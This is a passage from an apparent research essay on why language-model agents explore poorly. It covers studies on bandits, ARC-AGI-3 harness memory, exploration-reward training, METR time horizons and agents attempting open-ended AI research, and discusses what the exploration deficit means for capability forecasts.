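The effect of providing uncertainty estimates is harder to interpret because the estimates also save the model work. Providing them only on request could reduce this problem. A model that is motivated to explore but can't identify informative actions has a reason to request them, while a model that is making little effort may not. A model that assigns no value to exploring wouldn't request them either, so this test works best when the prompt has already stated the decision horizon and the scoring rule.

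### Fitting goals and errors to the same choices

Researchers can also leave the task unchanged and use a mathematical model to estimate both an agent's goals and its errors from its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

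Each model played three games with a scripted partner for one to five rounds. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. Depending on the game, the number was a contribution to a common fund, a payment towards preventing a shared loss, or the effort put into harvesting a resource that could run out. The choices also raised or lowered an environmental score.

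The goal part of the mathematical model has weights for money, equality and the environment, and a further number for how the money weight divides between the player's own earnings and its partner's. The error part has five settings:

- δ is how much later outcomes count compared with immediate ones.
- ω is the chance that the player looks only one step ahead.
- β is how reliably it picks the actions it values more.
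- b is its tendency to repeat its last action.
- ε is the chance that it chooses completely at random.

In any given situation, the probability of choosing action a is then

$$P(a) = \frac{\varepsilon}{11} + (1-\varepsilon)\left[\omega S(a) + (1-\omega) L(a)\right]$$

where L(a) is the probability that a player planning to the end of the game picks a, and S(a) the same probability for a player that looks one step ahead. The settings β, b and δ enter through these two terms, and 11 is the number of available actions.

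In this model, a player may refuse to give up one token now for 1.5 tokens in the next round because it values next-round tokens at less than two-thirds of present ones, because it didn't look ahead, or because it cares about something other than tokens. Choices in the final round help to separate these causes because there are no later rounds to discount or plan for. Any refusal in that round must come from the player's goals or from noise in its choices.

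Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. They did this with each of 24 persona prompts, which told the model what to value, and also with no persona. The personas provide a partial answer key because the researchers knew which goals they had asked for.

The correlation between estimated and intended weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games. The method separated extreme goals well but not similar ones. For example, intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced average estimates of 0.471 and 0.484. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the shared-loss game but 0.423 in the harvesting game. The language models may have followed that persona less closely when harvesting, or the mathematical model may describe the harvesting game badly.

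The full model predicted new choices better than a version that fitted the goals but assumed near-perfect planning, and better than one that fitted only the errors and fixed the goals at their intended values. The fitted goals and the fitted errors therefore both helped to explain the choices. Settings fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model pursued its instructed goals perfectly.

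The method can predict choices well without having separated goals from errors correctly, and Abels and colleagues accept that fitting both together "does not establish a unique separation". For example, doubling the value of every outcome changes the choices exactly as doubling β does, so an agent that cares twice as much looks identical to one that chooses twice as precisely. The researchers avoid this problem by making the goal weights add up to one. Their estimates can then show what a model values relative to other things, but not how strongly it pursues any of them, which is what the weak-pursuit explanation is about.

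The method also rules out the strange explanations of behaviour by assumption. No player can prefer the worst action by its own standards, because β can't be negative. Goals depend only on tokens and the environment, which means a player can't simply like a particular number. The starting assumptions also favour long-term planning and few random choices. These assumptions are reasonable, but the researchers chose them rather than inferring them from the data.

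The study does not test exploration, because its prompts gave the model the rules, the number of rounds and the partner's strategy, which left it little to find out. A bandit version would need extra settings for the model's prior and its assumed decision horizon, and each setting would add another possible explanation for the same choices.

The researchers also compared the games with 15 sets of one-off choices, such as dividing money between oneself and a stranger. Ten sets were established tests and five were new. Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because the models kept more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted even in the final rounds. Simple questions about a model's preferences may therefore be a poor guide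 to the goals it acts on.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with measurements of internal activity. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, saw a whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, as a goal-directed agent with limited skill would. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

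A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour is consistent with either a second goal or a false belief that the key was useful.

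The researchers looked for such beliefs by training a probe, a small neural network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activity. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. They then treated its predictions as the model's belief about the grid and worked out which moves would be best if that belief were true.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness can explain a substantial share of the failures.

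Some of these matches are coincidences, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. The decoded map is also an imperfect record of how the model represented the grid. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one, so it was probably using information that the probe missed. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded-grid figure above the real-grid one, but also made it easier for a move to count as right.

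The researchers also tested whether the model acts on the information that the probe finds. They copied in internal activity from a run in which the agent or goal was elsewhere and checked whether the model's moves changed. The moves changed when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, but not when they replaced it in single layers at the points in the text where the probe had found the map. The map may therefore be a by-product of the processing that chooses the move.

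Even at face value, the 57.9% figure separates weak pursuit from mistaken belief and lack of skill, but it doesn't separate the last two from each other. The correct grid was in the prompt, so a faulty internal map is a mistaken belief caused by a lack of skill in reading the grid.

Exploration matters only when part of the grid is hidden. In early trials with partly hidden grids, gpt-oss-20b walked into walls and known dead ends, even on a high reasoning setting. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had the same narrow focus, though the researchers did not see it walk into walls. Extra reasoning did not help gpt-oss-20b, which is some evidence against weak pursuit, but these trials were informal. A probe for a model's estimate of its remaining steps, or of what hidden squares contain, would test the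 three explanations more directly.

### Whether a model's goals can be measured at all

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to all these methods. It argues that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of that system. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the run fits all three goals equally well. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as searching.

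The same problem arises with language models. A model may score low at "get the highest reward" and high at "get a decent reward quickly", and we can't determine from its behaviour which goal to measure it against. The paper argues that looking inside the model doesn't solve this, because many different internal mechanisms can serve one goal. In an experiment with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks, classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is only limited evidence against probes like the one in the grid study, because those probes use a network's activity during a task instead of its weights.

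A measurement can depend on a chosen standard and still be useful. A car's fuel consumption depends on the test route, but figures from an agreed route help predict what the car will use elsewhere. Researchers can likewise fix a goal, a task and a standard of comparison, then check whether the resulting score predicts behaviour they haven't yet seen. Abels and colleagues' study is a modest example, with successful predictions from one game to another. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that such measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

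On this view, weak pursuit can mean that a model would explore more and get better results if the stakes were higher. Researchers can test that without assuming a hidden quantity of motivation. The objection still limits how far they can generalize from a score, because a result from a small grid or a five-round game is weak evidence about how a model would pursue a goal over weeks of open-ended work.

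### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how two test results could change the probability of each explanation. Suppose that all three explanations start at 1/3, that telling the model its decision horizon changes little, and that telling it to explore changes nothing. Fish and colleagues found roughly the first result, and Akke and colleagues found roughly the second. The table uses invented likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each result if a given explanation is true.

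| | Weak pursuit | Mistaken assumptions | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood that stating the horizon changes little | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood that ordering exploration changes nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product of the two likelihoods | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Final probability | 22% | 11% | 67% |

Each final probability is the product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.95. The starting probabilities cancel out because they are equal.

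The likelihood of 0.3 is disputable because it assumes a model that pursues its goal weakly will usually explore when told to. If such a model often ignores instructions to explore, 0.6 may be a better figure, and the final probabilities become 36% for weak pursuit, 9% for the remaining explanation and 55% for inability. Inability is still the most probable explanation, but its lead over weak pursuit falls from about three to one to about three to two.

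The calculation also treats both results as if they came from one model doing one task, but the first came from Gemini 1.5 Pro on a purchasing task and the second from newer models choosing chemistry experiments. Weak pursuit could explain the purchasing result and inability the chemistry result, so strictly the likelihoods can't be multiplied. The choice of study can also reverse the answer. In Park and colleagues' map task, an order to explore did help GPT-4.1. If that result replaces the chemistry one, and the second row of likelihoods becomes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the calculation gives 65% for weak pursuit, 13% for mistaken assumptions and 21% for inability.

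Two results from the same model may also not be independent, because a model that ignores one added sentence will probably ignore another. Once it has ignored the decision horizon, the likelihoods of its ignoring the order might be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 under the three explanations. The second result would then change the probabilities only slightly, from 41%, 12% and 47% to 38%, 12% and 49%.

Starting with a probability of 1/3 for each explanation assumes that exactly one is true, but several can be true at once. Suppose a model plans for five attempts when it has 100, and also can't identify promising options that it hasn't tried. Telling it about the 100 attempts may change nothing, because it still can't identify which options to try. Giving it a list of promising options may also change nothing, because it still plans for only five attempts. Each test alone would seem to rule out a cause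 that is present. Making both changes at once would reveal both causes, because the model would then explore much more. Testing every combination of the five changes in the earlier table would take 32 versions of a prompt, which is practical for a short bandit task.

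## Whether training is removing the deficit

Developers replace their models every few months, so a failure in one model may be gone in the next. Exploration already shows signs of improving. Schmied and colleagues lowered regret by fine-tuning, and newer models explored more in Fish and colleagues' purchasing task. The largest gains have come on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by acting.

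### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions for AI systems, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the available actions include up to five keys, an undo and clicking on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Models learn from their prompt only that this is a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply.

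The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge gives few clues. A player might press a key, see a block move, and then test whether the block can pass through a wall. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic rules. Later levels combine several rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

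The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the number of actions the model took and h the median number among the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game scored on five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

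Exploratory actions count against the score as much as actions that carry out a plan, so a player must explore enough to learn the rules but not so much that it loses most of its score.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the results. A model would score about that much by finishing only the first level, at human pace, in one of every 13 games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). All three scores are for games that the foundation keeps private.

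### How much of the gain is memory

A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each frame and passes its chosen action to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over the model's visible reply to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but does not carry over its private reasoning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders found that losing this reasoning forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again before every action.

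The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square only about 40 frames fit. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the start of that level before finishing it.

Bigio and Sanders let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its private reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with a summary. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But ARC Prize found a similar effect when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the private games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes deleted messages.

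| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Even with no private reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in its best run with the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness but hardly any in the Provider Adapter. This fits Bigio and Sanders's observation, since a model that loses its reasoning between turns has to reason more on each one. Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because without it the model puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

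Astra could therefore explore these games well enough to finish nearly all of them, and most of its shortfall in the Standard harness came from lost memory. In the chemistry and map experiments, changing the record of past attempts also affected how well models explored.

The harness with more memory is also closer to how people use these models, because OpenAI keeps the models' reasoning and summarises long conversations in its own products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for the test. But he says comparing providers with different settings may be unfair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do, but the rise since March has to be measured in the Standard harness.

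Better memory may explain part of that rise. The Standard harness lets each model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. A model that keeps better notes loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning, even if it chooses its actions no better than before.

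Better memory can't explain everything, however. With both kinds of memory and maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 98.6% on the private ones. In the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood the rules, it usually finished about as quickly as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

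So Astra succeeded without exploring more. It either chose more informative actions or worked out more from each result, and the scores don't show which. The same ambiguity applies to Claude Opus 5, because according to ARC Prize's analysis, its stronger logical reasoning made better exploration possible.

Some programs built around a model force it to check its conclusions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which records every frame and requires any guess about the rules to reproduce that record before the model takes another action. Its creator reports a score of 99.9% on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such entries, and their designers can study the public games in advance. Still, the design shows that a model can replace some new actions with better inference from old ones.

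### What success on these games leaves open

In the earlier search tasks, models settled for mediocre early results. On HillSearch, for example, stopping at a low hill still earned some reward. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't reward settling early, because a level earns nothing until the player completes it. A player can still commit too early to a wrong theory of the rules, but it will keep seeing evidence that the theory has failed.

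The games are also deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player doesn't have to judge whether a good result was luck, as it would on a bandit. A model could therefore master these games and still choose the worse button on a two-button bandit after an unlucky start.

Developers may also have trained models on similar games. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, which used static grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified the colours that the numbers in a puzzle stood for, although the prompt never explained the code. A developer could have a model generate and practise on millions of similar puzzles. To make such practice less effective, the foundation designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones, but practice on other unfamiliar games could still help.

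Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the public release of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

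Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A player that already knows the rules of a genre doesn't need to explore much. Such training would raise scores without teaching the model what to do when its first guess about the rules is wrong.

### How training on a sound method can produce greed

The effects of training are easier to see in bandits, because researchers can check which option was best. Chen et al. trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-option bandits. Training games lasted 50 choices and test games lasted 300. The prompt always gave the number of tries and the average payoff for each option.

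The study used four kinds of training. The first rewarded the model with the payoffs themselves. The second used the chosen option's true average payoff, so that luck didn't affect the reward. The third gave the model a point whenever its choice matched UCB's, and the fourth trained it on worked examples of the UCB calculation. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did in 64 test games of the kind it had trained on. A run counts as abandoning the best option if the model never chose it from choice 150 onwards.

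| Player | Best-looking option chosen, first 50 choices | Average payoff over 300 choices | Best option chosen over 300 choices | Runs that abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.7% | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on payoffs | 78.3% | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on true averages | 83.7% | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.4% | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
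| Trained on worked UCB examples | 83.5% | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| UCB | 83.3% | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy choice | 90.0% | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

Training clearly improved the model's play. It did well in games six times as long as the ones it had trained on, and much of the skill carried over to bandits with a different kind of payoff. The untrained model chose the best-looking option less than half the time early on, so its main problem wasn't under-exploration, and it earned more by becoming greedier.

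The drawback was that in a few runs the trained models permanently stopped choosing the best option, which never happened before training. This happened in six runs with the model rewarded for matching UCB and in three with UCB itself, a difference that could easily be chance. The higher average outweighed these failures over 300 choices, but they would matter more in a much longer game.

Chen et al. found the cause in the model's written reasoning. UCB, in the version they used, gives each option the score

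$$Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where Q is the option's average payoff so far, N the number of times the player has tried it, t the total number of choices and C a constant, here 0.5. The model that earned points for matching UCB had instead settled on

$$Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N+1)}{N}}$$

The model's formula looks similar to UCB, but its bonus for a neglected option never grows. Suppose one option averages 1.0 and another paid 0 on its only try. Under UCB, the neglected option's bonus rises from 0.99 after 50 choices to 1.10 after 125, when its score passes the other option's and the player tries it again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.42, so the player never goes back.

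The student could earn most of the available reward by always taking the best-looking option, without learning when to explore. UCB itself took that option in 83% of its first 50 choices, and the share rose as the game went on. Chen et al. describe the same imbalance more generally, with exploratory choices so rare in the training data that the many exploitative ones outweigh their signal.

Model size also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model made no progress when Chen et al. rewarded it according to the true averages, though it did learn from UCB. Learning to explore from rewards alone is hard because an exploratory choice may increase reward only many choices later, and the model has to connect the later reward to that choice.

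### What rewards for finished tasks teach

The same problem arises when developers reward agents for completing tasks. Suppose an agent trains in simulated kitchens, where it has to fetch a mug within a limited number of steps. It can go straight to the cupboard, where the mug usually is, or look around first. Let f be the share of kitchens with the mug in the cupboard. Let c be the chance that looking around there makes the agent run out of steps, and g the chance that it saves the task when the mug is elsewhere. Looking around first raises the success rate only when

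$$(1-f)g > fc$$

With f = 0.95, c = 0.1 and g = 0.8, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.095, so training would favour going straight to the cupboard. In unfamiliar kitchens where f is only 0.3, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.03, so the habit that training rewarded is a bad one there.

A success-only reward also gives no credit for what the agent learns along the way. An attempt that finds the mug at once and one that finds it after checking every drawer both earn a reward of 1, even though the agent learns far more about the kitchen from the second. And once an agent always goes straight to the cupboard, it produces no exploratory attempts for training to reinforce.

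In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues tested for this in three text environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They let each model explore for up to 100 steps with no task to complete, and measured its checkpoint coverage, the share of a preset list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered.

When trained on task success alone, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B became much better at the tasks but worse at finding out about the environment. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 23.4% to 73.9%, while its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 24.9% to 68.4%, while its coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

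After training, Qwen2.5-7B mostly just stopped sooner. It averaged between 37 and 63 steps before training, depending on the environment, and between 7 and 12 afterwards. There was no task to fail here, but the habit of finishing quickly did harm when there was one. In failed attempts, a model trained only on task success had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error. It often repeated an action that the environment had already rejected.

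Qwen3-4B's results were less uniform. In the household environment, it used more steps after training, and its coverage fell only from 35.5% to 32.8%. Most of its drop in coverage came from the other two environments, where coverage fell by about half.

### Rewarding exploration as well

The researchers then mixed exploration into the training, with one free-exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and rewarded the exploration attempts for checkpoint coverage. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. In failed attempts, its repetition rate was 24.9% instead of 63.4%, and it recovered from 20.1% of its errors.

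The difference grew when the model could explore before receiving its task: the success rate rose to 79.5% with mixed training and fell slightly, to 73.5%, with task training alone. Training a model only to explore raised its success rate on tasks from 23.4% to 48.7%, even though it received no reward for completing them. Mixed training helped most clearly when the researchers moved objects and changed the household rules. The model trained on tasks alone performed much worse after these changes, while the model with mixed training declined least when it explored first.

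These gains add to Schmied and colleagues' evidence that small models can learn to explore, but they don't yet show a general skill. The models were tested in the same kinds of environment they trained in, and task success improved by only a few percentage points. The reward also requires a list of what there is to discover. Designers can write one for a simulated kitchen, but not easily for a research project whose useful discoveries nobody knows in advance.

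Larger models did far better without this extra training. Average coverage was 49.3% for GPT-4.1 and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A Qwen3-4B without the extra training then attempted the tasks using each model's notes. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points and notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. So the stronger models were collecting useful information as well as exploring more widely.

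The study has no data on how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't show why the deficit was so small in that model. As the kitchen example suggests, varied training environments may be one reason. If a developer trains a model on thousands of very different environments, its old habits will often fail, and rewarding only task success will start to favor looking around first. Whether ordinary task training produces greedy behavior or exploration would then depend on how varied the environments are. General gains in reasoning and memory could also increase coverage, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies the range of training environments and keeps everything else fixed.

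### The age of the tested models

The experiments in which training made models greedier used small models, some of them old. Chen et al.'s Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, about two years before GPT-6 Astra. The newest model in *Look Before You Leap* is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the strongest in JafariRaviz and colleagues' search tasks is GPT-5, from August 2025. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, so a lag of a year between the tested models and the ones people now use is long enough for a finding to go out of date.

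Older results may still hold for newer models, though. GPT-6.1 Sol roughly matched the simple guessing rule in Karim and Keon's noisy search, but that is only one model on one task.

A more direct check would be to test GPT-6 Astra on the original HillSearch, TreeSearch and MaxSatSearch tasks, keeping its reasoning between queries. The most informative comparison would be between one run of 48 queries and the best of four runs of 12. If the four shorter runs still did better, Astra would be wasting queries in long runs as the older models did, despite its success on ARC-AGI-3. If the single run did at least as well and also matched the simple baselines, that would be good evidence that newer models no longer have this failure.

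## What the deficit implies for the growth of autonomous capability

Poor exploration slows an agent only in work that requires exploring. An agent adding a field to a web form mostly knows what to do before it starts, but one choosing its next experiment has to judge which option it would learn the most from. To find the cause of a crash in an unfamiliar system, an agent has to make changes that probably won't fix the crash but will narrow down the cause. And when its approach is failing, an agent has to give up partial progress for an alternative it knows little about, as a searcher on HillSearch has to leave a low hill to find the spike.

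Agents already do some parts of this work much better than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, where a score shows whether each change helped. The same models had low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

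### Counting the deficit twice

Poor exploration is a reason to lower a forecast of what agents will do only if the forecast doesn't already account for it. Suppose an agent completes 50% of a set of software tasks and would complete 60% if it explored well. The tasks it lost through poor exploration are already among its failures, so a forecaster who starts from 50% and subtracts ten points for poor exploration counts the deficit twice. Similarly, if every model in a series explored poorly, the growth rate across the series already reflects that.

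A forecast based on measured tasks needs a further discount for poor exploration only if the future work requires more exploration than those tasks did. If poor exploration lowers scores by 10 points on the measured tasks and would lower them by 30 on the future work, the right discount is 20 points. Tests of separate skills, such as how fast a model writes code, may involve no exploration at all, so a forecast built from them has to allow for the whole deficit.

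If exploration has recently improved faster than other abilities, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest it may have, a trend fitted mostly to older models will instead underestimate autonomous capability.

### METR's task time horizon

A common whole-task measure is the task time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

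METR's tasks require some exploration. They include problems in machine-learning research engineering, where a model that settles on its first idea will tend to score worse than one that tries several. Lower scores shorten the model's measured time horizon, so a forecast based on that horizon already reflects part of the exploration deficit.

However, changing the mix of tasks can considerably change the trend and any forecast based on it. For the January estimates, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. METR did not choose the tasks by how much exploration they require, so these changes don't measure the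 deficit.

The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the most that the existing tasks can measure. Forecasts for projects lasting weeks therefore go beyond the measured tasks, and such projects may well require more exploration than those tasks do.

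*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) offers some evidence that longer tasks are also harder in other ways. Two contractors and a researcher labelled METR's tasks for "messiness", a set of features expected to make tasks harder. Longer tasks tended to be messier, very few short tasks were very messy, and models had low success rates on tasks that were both long and messy.

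This supports a discount less than it seems to. Longer tasks also tend to be messier, so the low success rates may come mainly from length. Because of this overlap, models had to handle more mess to extend their horizons, so the trend already includes some of this effect. The researchers also chose the features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure and may make the labels a poor guide to later models. Finally, the messiness score doesn't isolate exploration.

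Experience so far gives little reason to forecast slower growth than the trend implies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes software engineering forecasts that seemed much too conservative a month after they were made. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Lowering the forecasts further to account for poor exploration would have made them less accurate.

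### How long a delay

Suppose some future work does need more exploration than METR's tasks, and that this shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor k. If horizons double every D months, the model's successors make up the lost ground after

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 k$$

Halving the achievable length delays progress by one doubling, which takes about 4 months at the pace since 2023 and 7 months at the pace since 2019. Even if the work cut the achievable length to an eighth, the delay would be 12 months at the faster pace and 21 at the slower one. Nobody has measured k, so these figures only show how long a delay a deficit of a given size would cause.

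A constant k shifts the forecast later without changing the rate of growth, but a k that rises with task length also slows growth. If k doubled each time the measured horizon quadrupled, the horizon for exploratory work would double half as often. At the faster pace, the eight doublings from a working day to about a working year would then take 64 months instead of 32. Long-range forecasts therefore depend more on whether the deficit grows with task length than on its size today. If training removed the deficit, k would fall to 1 and the delay would disappear.

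### When one part of the work lags

Forecasts about research often start from a different quantity, the speed-up that AI gives to particular activities. Suppose exploration takes a share s of the time in a project. AI makes that part b times faster and the rest a times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1-s}{a} + \frac{s}{b}}$$

The table shows the result when exploration takes a fifth of the time.

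| Speed-up of the other work | Exploration no faster | Exploration twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Faster exploration shortens a project by a larger fraction when everything else is fast. Doubling the speed of exploration shortens the project by a sixth in the first row and by more than a third in the second.

Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already encountered it at a different step, human review, which has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code.

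The true value of s is uncertain, but an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude provides a rough low estimate. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, developing ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1% of researchers' working time but accounted for only 4.2% of the Claude sessions and 2.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. If s is 7.1% and all work except exploration becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is limited to 6.1 times. The estimate of s is low because researchers also explore when they choose measurements or decide that a method has failed, and the study counts that time under other headings.

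The formula also treats exploration as work that agents do at different speeds. An agent can finish quickly by exploring badly, so b has to measure the time needed to reach equally good results.

### Six days on an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after about five. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

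They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' starting ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

The agents went wrong in deciding which ideas to keep. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods, but it dropped two of them after seeing some basic positive results from the first. The tabular-data agent tried six approaches to building a detector and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this argument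 a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents made opposite mistakes, giving up promising ideas on weak evidence and then holding on to failing projects despite strong evidence. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their usage budget unspent. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit early, so they had added a rule requiring 48 hours of exploration before writing. The rule, which a second agent could waive, did not solve the problem.

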